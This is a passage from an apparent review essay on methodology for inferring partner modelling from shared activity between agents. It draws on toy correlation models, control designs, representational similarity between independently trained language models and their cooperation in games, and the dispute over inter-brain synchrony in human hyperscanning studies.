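A toy case makes the problem concrete. The calculation and the arguments built on it are original illustrations, not published results. Suppose that each agent's activity along its shared direction is a single number. In the first pair, both agents receive the same signal s, and each adds noise of its own, meaning activity unrelated to anything in the other agent:

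A = s + n_A

B = s + n_B

The signal and the two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The covariance between the agents is then 1, and each agent's activity has a variance of 2, so

correlation = 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5

Neither agent has any model of the other. In the second pair, agent B has a private goal g, and agent A holds an estimate of it with an error e:

A = g + e + n_A

B = g + n_B

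Every term again has a variance of 1. The covariance is still 1, but A's activity now has a variance of 3, so

correlation = 1/√(3 × 2) = 1/√6 ≈ 0.41

The pair with a partner model has the lower correlation. Even if A's estimate were perfect, the correlation would rise only to 0.5, the same as for the pair without a model. With other variances, the pair with a partner model could have the higher correlation. We therefore cannot use the size of the correlation to choose between the explanations.

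A better estimate can even lower the correlation. Suppose g and e are normally distributed and A's only evidence about the goal is the noisy value g + e. Half the variance of that value is error, so by Bayes' rule A's best estimate is half the value. Halving it cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5. But it also shrinks the estimate without shrinking the other noise in A's activity, so the correlation drops to 0.5/√(1.5 × 2), or about 0.29.

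The toy case also fails to distinguish modelling from sensing. Suppose B's visible action is g + e, because its moves reflect its goal imperfectly. An agent that only registers this action has the activity g + e + n_A, which is also the equation for the agent with a model. Partner encoding and partner modelling therefore produce the same correlation of 0.41. They differ in what A does with the signal afterwards, which the correlation doesn't measure.

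Neural synchrony between people also does not always increase when a task calls for more prediction. *Interpersonal neural synchrony when predicting others' actions during a game of rock-paper-scissors* reports more synchrony when participants played together than when they played alone, but no evidence of an increase when they made explicit predictions about each other's actions. Prediction may still contribute to synchrony, since people may predict an opponent's actions without being told to.

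### Why the leftover correlation cannot define modelling

An obvious response is to subtract the simpler explanations and see what remains. *Investigating EEG Interbrain Synchrony* (Cassioli, Bellaert and colleagues, 2025) defines true inter-brain synchrony this way, as the dependence between two people's brain signals that common external sources, movement, attention and chance do not explain. Under this definition, the synchrony should also reflect a mechanism that promotes social interaction.

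Subtraction works well against the current common input. Suppose that both agents in the second pair also see a scene s with a variance of 1:

A = s + g + e + n_A

B = s + g + n_B

The correlation is now 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58. A researcher who has measured s can use partial correlation to remove its contribution from both recordings, which returns the correlation to 0.41. The same step reduces the first pair's correlation to zero. So far, the method distinguishes the pair with a model from the pair without one.

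The correlation test misses A's model of B when the researcher removes the evidence A used to form it. If A inferred B's goal g from the visible action g + e, removing that action from A's activity leaves only n_A, which is unrelated to anything in B. The correlation then falls from 0.41 to zero, although A's model of B is intact.

For a deterministic network, this outcome is unavoidable. Let h₀ be the network's starting state, o its observations and a its actions. With fixed weights, its hidden activity at step t is

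hₜ = F(h₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The function F has no other inputs, so the explorer's goal can affect the chaser's activity only by changing what the chaser observes. If two explorers with different goals produce the same observations, and the chaser takes the same actions, its hidden activity will be identical in both cases. Once a researcher holds the whole history fixed, the chaser's activity is a constant, so it cannot covary with or otherwise depend on the explorer, whether or not the chaser has a model of the explorer.

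Language models fit this description closely. In the conversations that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied, each prompt contained the agent's character profile, its own goal and the conversation so far, but not the partner's goal. A model picks its next words partly at random, but those words then become part of later prompts. A given prompt therefore produces the same hidden states whatever the partner's goal is, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

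A researcher who tries to regress out the whole history will usually find some correlation left, because a linear regression cannot reproduce everything that a network computes from its inputs. This remaining correlation then reflects the limits of the regression and does not show that the agents model each other.

The same difficulty arises for brains, although they are noisier than networks. Cassioli and colleagues insist that synchrony needs a physical medium, which between people must be the senses. A complete record of what both people sensed and did would then include everything that passed between them, and removing its effects should leave no synchrony. Cassioli and colleagues avoid this result because they control for a limited set of confounders and compare the interaction with a reference condition. Their proposal is therefore workable as an experiment, but it is unstable as a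 definition because the amount of synchrony left over depends on how thoroughly the researcher has measured the interaction.

We therefore have to define partner modelling by what an agent computes from its history and how it uses the result. From the same observations, a network could compute the explorer's average distance or the probability that the explorer is bold. Removing the history removes both, but only the probability could be part of a partner model.

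### A correct model that leaves no trace

Shared activity can also be absent when one agent does model the other. If agent B's goal g never changes during a recording, g has zero variance and therefore zero covariance with any other quantity. Agent A may rely on a perfect estimate of g at every step, but PLSC cannot detect that estimate, because z-scoring removes a constant estimate before PLSC searches for shared directions.

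The chaser and the explorer that Zhang, Phi and colleagues trained come close to this case, because the explorer's goal was the same in every episode. If the chaser had learned that goal, that knowledge could not appear as a shared dimension. The explorer's position and direction of movement change constantly, so a shared subspace will more readily capture them. A small shared subspace is therefore weak evidence against modelling, especially when the partner is predictable.

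Researchers can detect A's estimate of B's goal by varying that goal between episodes. Suppose B receives a new goal at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, while A forms one estimate per episode. Within an episode, the goal g and the estimate e are constant and only the noise varies, so the correlation is zero. If the researcher pools many episodes with different goals, without subtracting each episode's average, the correlation returns to 0.41. Whether researchers detect a model can therefore depend on whether they average over one episode or over all of them.

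Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their measure of synchrony between language models by pairing one model's hidden states with its partner's hidden states from one or more turns later. Synchrony declined sharply, which they took as evidence that the measure follows the interaction in real time and does not merely reflect static similarity. But each character kept the same goal throughout a conversation, so an estimate of that goal should match the partner's activity about as well two turns later as it does now. The delay probably removed something that changes from turn to turn, such as the topic of the latest message. It therefore tests for momentary coupling, and could discard a stable partner model along with the static similarity.

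### What each control can rule out

A control condition preserves some causes of shared activity and breaks others. If a real pair shows more shared activity than the control, the preserved causes cannot explain the difference, but any of the broken ones could. Pseudo-pairs therefore cannot rule out the shout in the laboratory as the cause. When a researcher combines one participant's recording with that of someone from another day, only one of the two recordings contains the shout, so the match disappears, just as it would if the control had broken a real social connection. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* makes the same point about shuffling the times within a recording and about scrambling its phases.

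| Control | What the researcher does | What a difference rules out | What can still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time shift | Moves one agent's recording in time relative to the other's | Chance matches between slow or rhythmic signals | Common input, and any effect of the interaction |
| Pseudo-pair | Combines agents from different sessions | A schedule or habits that recur in every session | Events unique to one session, and any contact between the agents |
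| Matched input without interaction | Gives two isolated agents the same scenes or text | Common input | Coordinated behaviour, sensing or modelling |
| Passive observer | Gives a third agent what a participant received, but no part in the interaction | Exposure to the scene and to the partner's behaviour | The participant's preparation of its own actions, or modelling that only participants do |
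| Replayed partner | Replaces the live partner with a recording of its actions | One-way sensing of the partner | Mutual adjustment, with or without models |
| Partial correlation | Removes what chosen variables predict | Linear effects of those variables | Unmeasured variables and non-linear effects |
| Partner swap | Replaces the partner with one that behaves differently | A response that is the same for every partner | A reaction to the new partner's visible behaviour |
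| Varied goal, fixed scene | Compares identical scenes after the partner has pursued different goals | The current scene and the partner's current behaviour | Memory of the partner's earlier moves |

Pseudo-pairs are more useful when they preserve more of the original situation. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to identify it. They built pseudo-pairs from rounds that concerned the same shape at a similar stage of the game, and also tried to match the number of turns and the outcome. The two players in a pseudo-pair both had experience of the shape, but not with each other. GPT-5 agents used nearly the same words as their partners, but the overlap was statistically indistinguishable from that in pseudo-pairs. Human partners overlapped more than human pseudo-pairs did, and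 the gap grew over time. The agents' agreement therefore seems to come from a vocabulary that all of them would use for the task. Wang and colleagues call the comparison a diagnostic check rather than a causal test, because the matching was imperfect. Simulated agents allow a stricter version, because a researcher can insert the same shout at the same moment of every session so that the pseudo-pairs preserve it.

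When Zhang, Phi and colleagues placed a divider between two mice, the correlation between their brains fell significantly. But the divider ended every kind of interaction at once, so we can't tell from the drop which kind mattered. Controls that remove less are more informative. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* describes an experiment in which groups of three people solved a puzzle together. The same measurements were taken while people solved the puzzle alone, watched two others solve it, and watched a film together. The solo puzzle preserved the hand movements, and the two viewing conditions preserved much of the visual input. Synchrony was higher when the group worked jointly, so movement or sight alone is unlikely to be the cause. But the participants may still have been responding to each other's visible actions without estimating each other's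 intentions.

The passive-observer control has a similar weakness. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave a language model the same background and conversation as a participant but no instruction to reply. Its hidden states predicted the partner's less well than a real participant's did, so reading the text cannot account for the whole effect. However, a participant's hidden states at the end of the prompt also feed into its reply, which the partner then reads, so the difference may come from preparing to speak. An observer may also model the partner, just as a spectator at a chess match can work out what a player is planning. If observers and participants form the same estimate of the partner, subtracting the observer's result from the participant's removes that estimate's contribution.

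A replayed partner repeats its recorded actions whatever the other agent does. If shared activity is weaker with the recording than with the live partner, mutual adjustment probably contributes to it. If it is just as strong, the agent may be responding to visible actions or modelling the partner, because a recording can still reveal a goal. If a deterministic chaser starts in the same state, receives the same observations and takes the same actions as in the live game, its activity will be identical. The replay therefore tests for mutual adjustment only when the chaser does something new and the recorded explorer fails to respond. Ezaki and colleagues presented frozen states from their simulations to language models and measured the models' responses to each description. They note that replaying a fixed sequence of states cannot test feedback.

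Swapping the partner can show whether an agent carries forward an estimate of its partner. After seeing two bold moves, the chaser considers a bold explorer 16 times as likely as a timid one. Suppose a researcher then replaces the explorer with a timid one that looks the same. By Bayes' rule, each escape divides the odds by four, so they still favour a bold explorer by four to one after the first escape, are even after the second, and favour a timid explorer only after the third. A chaser that uses this estimate should therefore make predictable mistakes just after the swap, and more of them after a longer run of bold moves. A chaser that responds only to the current positions would not be affected by the previous partner's moves.

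The most direct control is to vary the hidden goal while holding the visible scene fixed. The researcher lets the chaser play several steps against a bold explorer in some episodes and a timid one in others, then places both pairs in the same positions. Any difference in the chaser's activity at that moment must come from the earlier steps. The difference could still be a memory of particular moves, so the researcher should also vary how the explorer reveals its type. For example, a bold explorer might reveal its boldness on the left side of the grid in one episode and on the right in another. If the chaser's activity is similar in those two episodes but different after playing timid explorers, it follows the explorer's type more closely than its route. The researcher would still have to test whether the chaser uses that activity.

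Another check is to change the explorer's goal in a way that has no visible effect at first. The chaser's activity should stay exactly the same until the explorer's behaviour provides evidence of the change. If it changes earlier, information about the goal has leaked to the chaser, for example through a line of text that the researcher accidentally included in both agents' prompts.

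## Shared structure between agents that have never interacted

To attribute shared activity to an interaction, a researcher needs to know how much activity two agents would share if they had never met. This can be a large amount in both animals and artificial networks.

### Animals that performed the same task separately

In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded activity in the motor cortex, a brain region that controls movement, while three monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. The 21 sessions were recorded separately, so no moment in one corresponded to a moment in another. The researchers therefore paired trials with the same target and aligned them by time since the movement began. They reduced each recording to its ten directions of greatest variance and used CCA to find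 the directions that matched best.

Each comparison had 1,800 rows (15 trials per target, with 15 time bins per trial) for 20 features, or 90 rows per feature. This is more than the 50 that Helmer and colleagues found necessary for a correlation of 0.3, though neighbouring time bins are not independent.

The researchers compared the correlations with a ceiling and two floors. For the ceiling, they repeatedly split a single monkey's session into two sets of trials, aligned the two sets and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations. For the first floor, they shuffled the targets and aligned stretches of activity from random times. For the second, they aligned artificial data that had the same covariances as the real recordings but was otherwise random. In the 126 comparisons between different monkeys, the correlations were far above both floors and nearly as high as the ceiling.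 A decoder trained on one monkey's aligned activity also predicted another monkey's hand path almost as accurately as a decoder trained on that other monkey.

Much of this match depends on similar behaviour. Four mice that reached for a joystick moved less consistently than the monkeys, and their activity matched less closely. In earlier recordings, activity matched less closely when one monkey performed two related tasks than when two monkeys performed the same task. But similar behaviour does not guarantee similar activity. Safaie and colleagues trained artificial networks to make the monkeys' reaches and penalised some of them for matching the activity of a network trained earlier. The penalised networks moved just as accurately, but their activity matched less closely. The researchers therefore attribute the match between animals to constraints on brain circuits that members of a species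 share. The simulation supports the view that the match has some cause besides similar behaviour, but it cannot show that the cause is evolution.

The most instructive result concerns planning, which the researchers studied in two of the monkeys by examining the delay between the target's appearance and the signal to move. The monkeys' activity matched about as closely during this delay as during movement, and a classifier trained on one monkey's activity could identify which target the other was about to reach for. An intended target is a hidden property, like the explorer's goal in the grid world. The monkeys therefore shared activity that carried information about a hidden goal, although neither had any information about the other.

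Decoding a goal from a shared subspace is therefore weak evidence of partner modelling when both agents have goals of the same kind. Suppose a decoder trained to read the explorer's next destination from the explorer's activity also works on the chaser's activity. The chaser may have predicted where the explorer will go, or it may be planning its own route to the same tile. To tell which, a researcher would need episodes in which the agents are heading for different places.

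### Networks trained independently

Artificial networks can resemble each other without a shared biology. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent data in more similar ways as they grow and improve, even if they process different kinds of data. They suggested that the networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality. As part of their evidence, they gave images to vision models and gave language models text that matched those images. The more capable a language model was, the more closely its arrangement of the items resembled a vision model's.

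Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the size of the networks had inflated some of these scores. The CKA score of two unrelated networks is not zero. If two networks each have d units, and the activity of every unit is independent noise, then for n inputs the score is approximately

CKA ≈ d/(n + d)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, two unrelated networks would score about 0.5. Units in real networks are correlated, which lowers the score, but wider networks still tend to score higher by chance. Deeper networks can also score higher if researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from.

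To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to one network so that the rows no longer matched, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They took the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ and rescaled the real score s:

corrected score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

They then reanalysed 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the CKA scores no longer rose systematically with scale.

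A different measure kept its correlation with the language model's ability, at about 0.85. For each item, the researchers listed its ten nearest neighbours in each network and counted how many appeared on both lists. Unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of neighbours, whatever their width. The networks increasingly agreed on which items were close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

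Researchers still disagree about what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks agree on the relations between items beyond close neighbours, but that convergence weakens when the test requires closer agreement on distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), argues that the evidence does not establish convergence on reality, because it would look the same if large training sets merely led models to organise data in similarly useful ways. Even then, if two language models encode text in similar ways, they will have related hidden activity whenever they read the same conversation, whether or not either is modelling the other.

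Models may also be more similar in how they read a problem than in how they answer it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In the middle layers, activity was slightly more similar between models that gave different answers (0.951) than between models that gave the same answer (0.906).

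Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. Chance may also contribute, because they used the ordinary CKA score on networks with far more units than there were problems. A high score can therefore arise without training or any experience of a partner.

### Similar language models cooperate better

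Potter and colleagues tested whether similarity of this kind predicts how well two language models work together. They used 23 open-weight models from eight families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, which made 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. For each pair, they averaged the CKA scores from the fixed texts over every combination of one layer from each model. On passages of general prose, the scores ranged from 0.106 for two Gemma models of different sizes to 0.92 for Phi-4 paired with itself. A model can score below 1 with itself because the average includes comparisons between layers that do different work.

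The pairs played four cooperation games:

- **Word guessing:** One model chooses a secret word beginning with a given letter and provides a one-word hint. The other guesses the word from the letter and the hint. They play once for each letter of the alphabet.
- **Public goods:** Each player starts with $100 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 30 per cent, and the players split it equally.
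- **Divide-a-dollar:** Each player demands part of a dollar. Both receive what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than a dollar, and otherwise neither receives anything.
- **Keynesian beauty contest:** Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer it is to two-thirds of the average of both numbers.

The last three games ran for five rounds, and after each round the players saw each other's choice and reasoning. To analyse the results, the researchers fitted the regression

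Yᵢⱼ = α + β × CKAᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where Yᵢⱼ is the outcome for models i and j. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ allow for models that do well or badly with every partner, so β estimates the effect of similarity beyond each model's general ability. Putting the lowest and highest similarity scores into the fitted equation gives the following predictions:

| Game | Outcome | Least similar pair | Most similar pair |
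|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | Correct guesses out of 26 | 9.0 | 14.8 |
| Public goods | A player's final money | $154 | $197 |
| Divide-a-dollar | A player's total winnings | $1.52 | $1.87 |
| Beauty contest | A player's points out of 500 | 421 | 436 |

Correct guesses increased by about 66 per cent. The effect was statistically significant in all four games, though small in the beauty contest. That game has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose zero, and at least one model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose zero whatever its partner did.

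In four creative tasks, two models separately brainstormed ideas for a story, a fictional biography, a haiku or the benefits of a holiday. Each then read both sets of ideas and wrote a final answer. The researchers collected ten answers per pair and used a classifier to count how many were distinct. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct answers. The decline was steepest for haiku and not statistically significant for stories. The quality of the answers showed no clear trend. Models with more similar partners also wrote answers closer to those they had written from their own ideas alone, as one would expect if similar partners contribute similar ideas.

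Potter and colleagues checked several other explanations. A strong model might work badly with a weak one, so they controlled for the difference in the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem-solving. The effect of similarity barely changed in word guessing, public goods and divide-a-dollar, but it was no longer significant in the beauty contest. They also controlled for differences in size, for whether the models were identical or from the same family, and for whether the models split text into tokens the same way, and similarity remained the strongest predictor of cooperation. Versions of CKA that correct for chance similarity gave nearly the same results, so the problem Gröger and colleagues identified is unlikely to explain them.

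Similar models might also do well only because they make similar choices. The researchers tested this in the three games with numerical choices by controlling for the gap between the players' numbers. Similarity still predicted success in the public goods and divide-a-dollar games, but not in the beauty contest.

Similarity in the first third of the layers had the largest effects overall. In word guessing, for example, the slope was 10.5 for early layers, 4.5 for middle layers and 3.5 for late ones. The researchers infer that cooperation depends on shared grounding in word meanings. They may be right, but the slopes alone don't establish this, because a slope gives the change in outcome for a one-point change in CKA. The early-layer slope will therefore be steeper if early-layer scores vary less from pair to pair. Relative to the width of its confidence interval, the effect in word guessing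 was about equally strong in all three groups of layers. For the distinctness of biographies, late layers had the largest effect.

### Standing similarity and coupling

The CKA scores measure a fixed similarity between two models, which they would have even if they never interacted. Coupling is a relation between their activity at particular moments of an interaction. A pair's similarity doesn't determine whether the two models are coupled. Two copies of Phi-4 in separate conversations on different subjects have the highest similarity in the study but no coupling, while a Gemma model and a Phi model in the same conversation may become coupled despite their low similarity.

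Similarity between agents that have never interacted can predict how well they cooperate because both may have a common cause, such as similar training data. In one example from Potter and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B chose the secret word "mystery" and gave the hint "puzzle", and a second copy of the model guessed correctly. When Falcon3-10B chose "moon" and gave the hint "night", GPT-OSS-20B guessed "midnight". Two models with the same associations between words will tend to succeed at this game even if neither represents the other, and even if the guesser receives the hint months after its partner wrote it.

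Potter and colleagues' hypothesis drew on findings that people whose brains respond similarly to videos are more likely to become friends (standing similarity) and that inter-brain synchrony is linked to cooperation (coupling). Their experiment with language models measured only standing similarity, so it can't show that coupling helps artificial agents cooperate.

Standing similarity can also mislead a researcher who measures coupling. Suppose models that encode text similarly have higher coupling scores when they read the same conversation, and also cooperate better. Coupling will then correlate with cooperation across pairs of models, even if nothing that happens during the interaction causes either. Following one pair through many conversations avoids this problem, because the pair's standing similarity stays the same and so cannot explain why coupling is stronger in one conversation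 than in another. Pseudo-pairs made from those conversations would provide a baseline for the same two models.

### Could similar models be treating each other as copies?

Alternatively, similar models might cooperate because each predicts its partner's behavior by working out what it would do itself. This method succeeds more often when the partner is similar. The models did not need to know who their partner was, since they could use the same method with everyone.

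Such reasoning could lead players to contribute more in the public goods game. Each dollar a player puts into the pot returns only 65 cents to it, so it should contribute nothing if it takes its partner's contribution as given. If it expects its partner to match whatever it does, each dollar returns $1.30, and it should contribute everything. The players' combined wealth grows only through contributions, by 30 cents for each dollar in the pot, so the similar pairs must have contributed more, because they finished with more money. This fits the idea that they treated each other as copies, but they may also have been more willing to reciprocate once they had read each other's reasoning.

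The evidence for copying is otherwise weak. Similarity had its strongest relative effect in word guessing, where the guesser's instructions never mentioned a partner. The model giving the hint was told that others would have to guess the word, so it could have chosen a hint that would work on itself. But shared word associations alone would produce the same advantage. The effect was smallest in the beauty contest, which depends more directly on anticipating the partner's choice, though the game's fixed equilibrium also left less room for an effect.

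The results count against a consistent advantage for identical pairs beyond what their similarity score predicts. The separate term for identical pairs was significant in the main experiments, but it was slightly negative and not significant when Potter and colleagues repeated them at a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random. These results don't rule out copying that works gradually better as partners become more alike, because the similarity score would already capture that advantage.

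The models' written reasoning is another clue. In a public goods game between Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B, Llama contributed $50 in the first round while noting that the other player might contribute much less. Gemma contributed $20, and Llama then expected it to contribute a similar amount in the second round. Llama's stated prediction came from Gemma's last move, not from Llama's own choice. This is a single example between dissimilar models, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its decision.

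A direct test would be to have each player predict its partner's contribution before every round. A player that treats its partner as a copy should predict its own contribution, so with a dissimilar partner its predictions should be wrong in the direction of its own contribution. If it learns about that particular partner, those errors should shrink over the rounds. Replacing the partner halfway through would show whether the player had formed an estimate of that partner or had only become better at the game.

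## The dispute over synchrony between human brains

Two people's brains can respond alike even if the people never interact, as when they watch the same film on different days. Neuroscientists therefore disagree about how to interpret similar brain activity in two people who are talking or playing together. Sceptics regard the similarity as a by-product of seeing and hearing the same things. Others think that it arises because each person predicts what the other will do, or that it helps people to interact.

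### How hyperscanning measures synchrony

Most hyperscanning studies use one of two techniques. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and tracks changes over milliseconds. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head to measure oxygen in the blood, from which researchers infer brain activity. Blood flow responds slowly, peaking about five seconds after neurons become active, and the light reaches only the outermost part of the brain. But fNIRS works well even when people move, so they can talk, sing or build a puzzle while wearing the sensors. Of the 215 studies that Hakim and colleagues reviewed, 119 used fNIRS.

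EEG signals contain rhythms, and the phase of a rhythm is its position in the cycle at a given moment. Many EEG studies use the phase-locking value (PLV), which measures how steady the difference between two phases is over T moments:

PLV = |e^(i(φ₁ − ψ₁)) + … + e^(i(φ_T − ψ_T))| / T

Here φ and ψ are the phases of the two people's rhythms. Each term is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of the phase difference, and the PLV is the length of the average arrow. If one rhythm always runs a quarter of a cycle behind the other, all the arrows point the same way and the PLV is 1. If the difference is zero half the time and a quarter of a cycle the other half, the PLV is 0.71. If the differences are spread evenly around the circle, the PLV is 0.

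Of the 119 fNIRS studies, 89 used wavelet coherence, which compares two signals at each moment and frequency. It can show, for example, that two people's blood-oxygen signals shared a fluctuation with a period of about 10 seconds during one part of a conversation. A constant delay between the signals does not lower the coherence score.

In an influential early fNIRS study, Jiang and colleagues (2012) recorded 10 pairs of people who talked either face to face or facing away from each other. Hamilton and colleagues report that synchrony in the left inferior frontal cortex increased during face-to-face dialogue. Both conditions involved conversation, so the sound of speech alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But people who face each other also see lips, gestures and expressions, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of seeing these from the effects of thinking about the other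 person.

A 2010 EEG study by Dumas and colleagues has a similar limitation. They asked pairs to imitate each other's hand movements, and found phase synchrony at the frequency of a brain rhythm linked to movement. The synchrony depended on whether the two people moved at the same time, not on whether one was imitating the other. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that each person was predicting the timing of the other's movements. Such predictions are about visible behaviour and do not require an estimate of the partner's goals.

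### Why synchrony may come from the shared situation

The sceptics' case starts with a 2004 study in which Hasson and colleagues scanned five people watching the same film. According to *Having a chat and then watching a movie*, their brains responded alike both in areas that process sights and sounds and in areas with more abstract functions. De Felice, Chand and colleagues, in *Relational Neuroscience*, call such results relatively unsurprising and compare them to two digestive systems processing the same meal in roughly the same way. Holroyd (2022), whom Hakim and colleagues cite, interprets synchrony between interacting people as a response to their shared environment.

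This explanation covers more than simple sensory reactions. Hamilton and colleagues describe studies in which people who interpreted a film similarly also had more similar brain activity, even though each watched alone. In another study, more than 100 adults watched educational videos alone, and the similarity of their EEG signals was related to how much they learned. Studies of teachers and students have linked inter-brain synchrony to learning and treated it as a sign of successful communication. But if attentive students process a lesson in similar ways, synchrony could predict learning even without interaction.

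The measures can also create synchrony or exaggerate it. Burgess explains a weakness of the PLV using the formula for the variance of the difference between two quantities x and y with correlation ρ:

var(x − y) = σ_x² + σ_y² − 2ρσ_xσ_y

The phase locking value (PLV) depends on how steady the difference between two rhythms is, so it cannot distinguish two linked brains from two brains with very regular rhythms. Suppose we measure how far each rhythm runs ahead of or behind a perfectly regular beat. If the two measurements each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9, the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. If they are unrelated but each has a variance of only 0.1, the variance of their difference is also 0.2. In Burgess's simulations, the true correlation accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in the PLV, and the regularity of the rhythms accounted for 76 per cent.

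Experimental tasks can change that regularity. Burgess also analysed recordings of 10 people who had separately looked at photographs of faces. After a photograph appeared, the PLV rose for very many connections between people who had never interacted.

As a remedy, Burgess recommended circular correlation, which measures whether two rhythms deviate from their expected phases in the same way at the same time. It performed far better in the simulations. But Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies*, found a problem with the usual formula. It measures deviations from a signal's average phase, and a rhythm that passes evenly through every phase has no meaningful average. In their simulations, moving the analysis window by less than 4 milliseconds changed the usual estimate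 9 to 30 times as much as it changed a corrected one. However, the corrected estimates correlated with the PLV at more than 0.99, so they may share the weakness that Burgess wanted to avoid.

Zimmermann and colleagues, who include Dumas, also found that short analysis windows inflate synchrony. Many EEG studies use one-second windows. For unrelated signals, the expected PLV is roughly 0.89/√N, where N is the number of independent phase differences in the window. Rhythms between 8 and 12 cycles per second provide about four independent values per second, so a one-second window gives a PLV of about 0.44 even if the two brains are unconnected. A ten-second window gives about 0.14. In real recordings, the estimates stabilised only with windows of 5 to 10 seconds. This inflation affects every condition in an experiment, so it need not create a difference between them, but a PLV of 0.4 from a one-second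 window is weak evidence by itself that two brains are connected.

Breathing and blood pressure complicate fNIRS studies because they change the oxygen in the blood independently of neural activity. Hakim and colleagues report that breathing has a cycle of about 4 seconds (0.25 Hz) and that a slower wave from blood pressure has a cycle of about 11 seconds (0.09 Hz). In one study that Hamilton and colleagues describe, pairs who sang or hummed together showed more synchrony than shuffled pairs at timescales of 3 to 13 seconds, a range that includes both cycles. People who sing together also tend to breathe together, which could account for some of the effect. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* recommends extra sensors that pick up blood flow in the scalp but not the brain, so that researchers can subtract that signal.

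### How mutual prediction could produce synchrony

*Social interactions between people of same and different generations* describes a continuing debate over inter-brain synchrony, with two main explanations: mutual prediction and similar processing of the same input. Antonia Hamilton set out the mutual-prediction account in a 2021 paper that Hakim and colleagues cite.

A simplified version of the account shows how it works. Let x be one person's actions over time and y the other's, each with a variance of 1. Suppose that each brain represents its owner's actions with weight a and the predicted actions of the partner with weight b. A sensor on the head adds the two together:

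A = ax + by

B = ay + bx

If the actions are uncorrelated and the predictions are accurate, the correlation between the brains is

correlation = 2ab/(a² + b²)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The two brain signals correlate strongly even though the actions do not, because x and y each contribute to both signals. If neither person represents the other's actions, b is zero and so is the correlation.

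The account makes several predictions that the common-input explanation does not. First, two people should synchronise even when they do different things at different times, if each follows what the other does. Suppose they take turns, so that their actions correlate at −0.5. If each brain represented only its owner's actions, the brains would also correlate at −0.5. With the weights above, they correlate at +0.5 instead. Conversation is a less clear test than silent turn-taking because speakers hear their own voices, so everything either person says is common input to both.

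Timing provides another test, since some of the activity in A that relates to y should come before the partner acts. EEG suits this test better than fNIRS, which measures a slow blood response that blurs differences in timing.

Synchrony should also increase when people try harder to predict each other, but the evidence is mixed. *Interpersonal neural synchrony when predicting others' actions during a game of rock-paper-scissors* found no such increase and concludes that synchrony may depend more on natural interaction than on deliberate prediction. Schneider, Moreau and colleagues (2026), in *Positive interactions and active mentalizing facilitate inter-brain synchronization in couples*, report that active mentalizing, or thinking about what is in another person's mind, promotes synchrony. Active mentalizing is closer to partner modelling than anything in the older experiments. But people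 who think about their partner's feelings may also look at the partner more or speak differently, and either could raise synchrony.

As in the earlier toy case, the formula cannot distinguish modelling from sensing, because it gives the same correlation whether y stands for an action the person predicts or one they have just seen.

### Real pairs and pseudo-pairs

Many researchers respond to the sceptics by comparing real pairs with pseudo-pairs. For example, *Analytical pipeline optimisation in developmental fNIRS hyperscanning data* describes how researchers can match a young child with another child's mother.

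Real groups usually show more synchrony than pseudo-groups. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* found that while groups discussed 10 dilemmas, synchrony was higher in real groups for all 10 pairs of brain regions. It was higher for none of them during the periods of fixation, when there was no discussion, which makes a permanent similarity between group members an unlikely explanation. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* found higher synchrony in real groups during deliberation for every pairing of regions except the one involving the right premotor cortex. *Inter-brain synchrony between undergraduate students during a naturalistic online seminar* found a very large statistical difference between true and random pairs, with a t value of about 23, and attributed the synchrony to specific interactions between students.

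But pseudo-groups lose the shared timing of a real discussion, just as pseudo-pairs lose the shout in the laboratory, and a large t value does not change this. *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* tested how much the timing matters, using simulated pairs and controlled visual stimuli. Changing what the two members of a pair saw without changing the timing barely reduced synchrony. The study concludes that earlier drops in synchrony after shuffling most likely came from breaking the timing.

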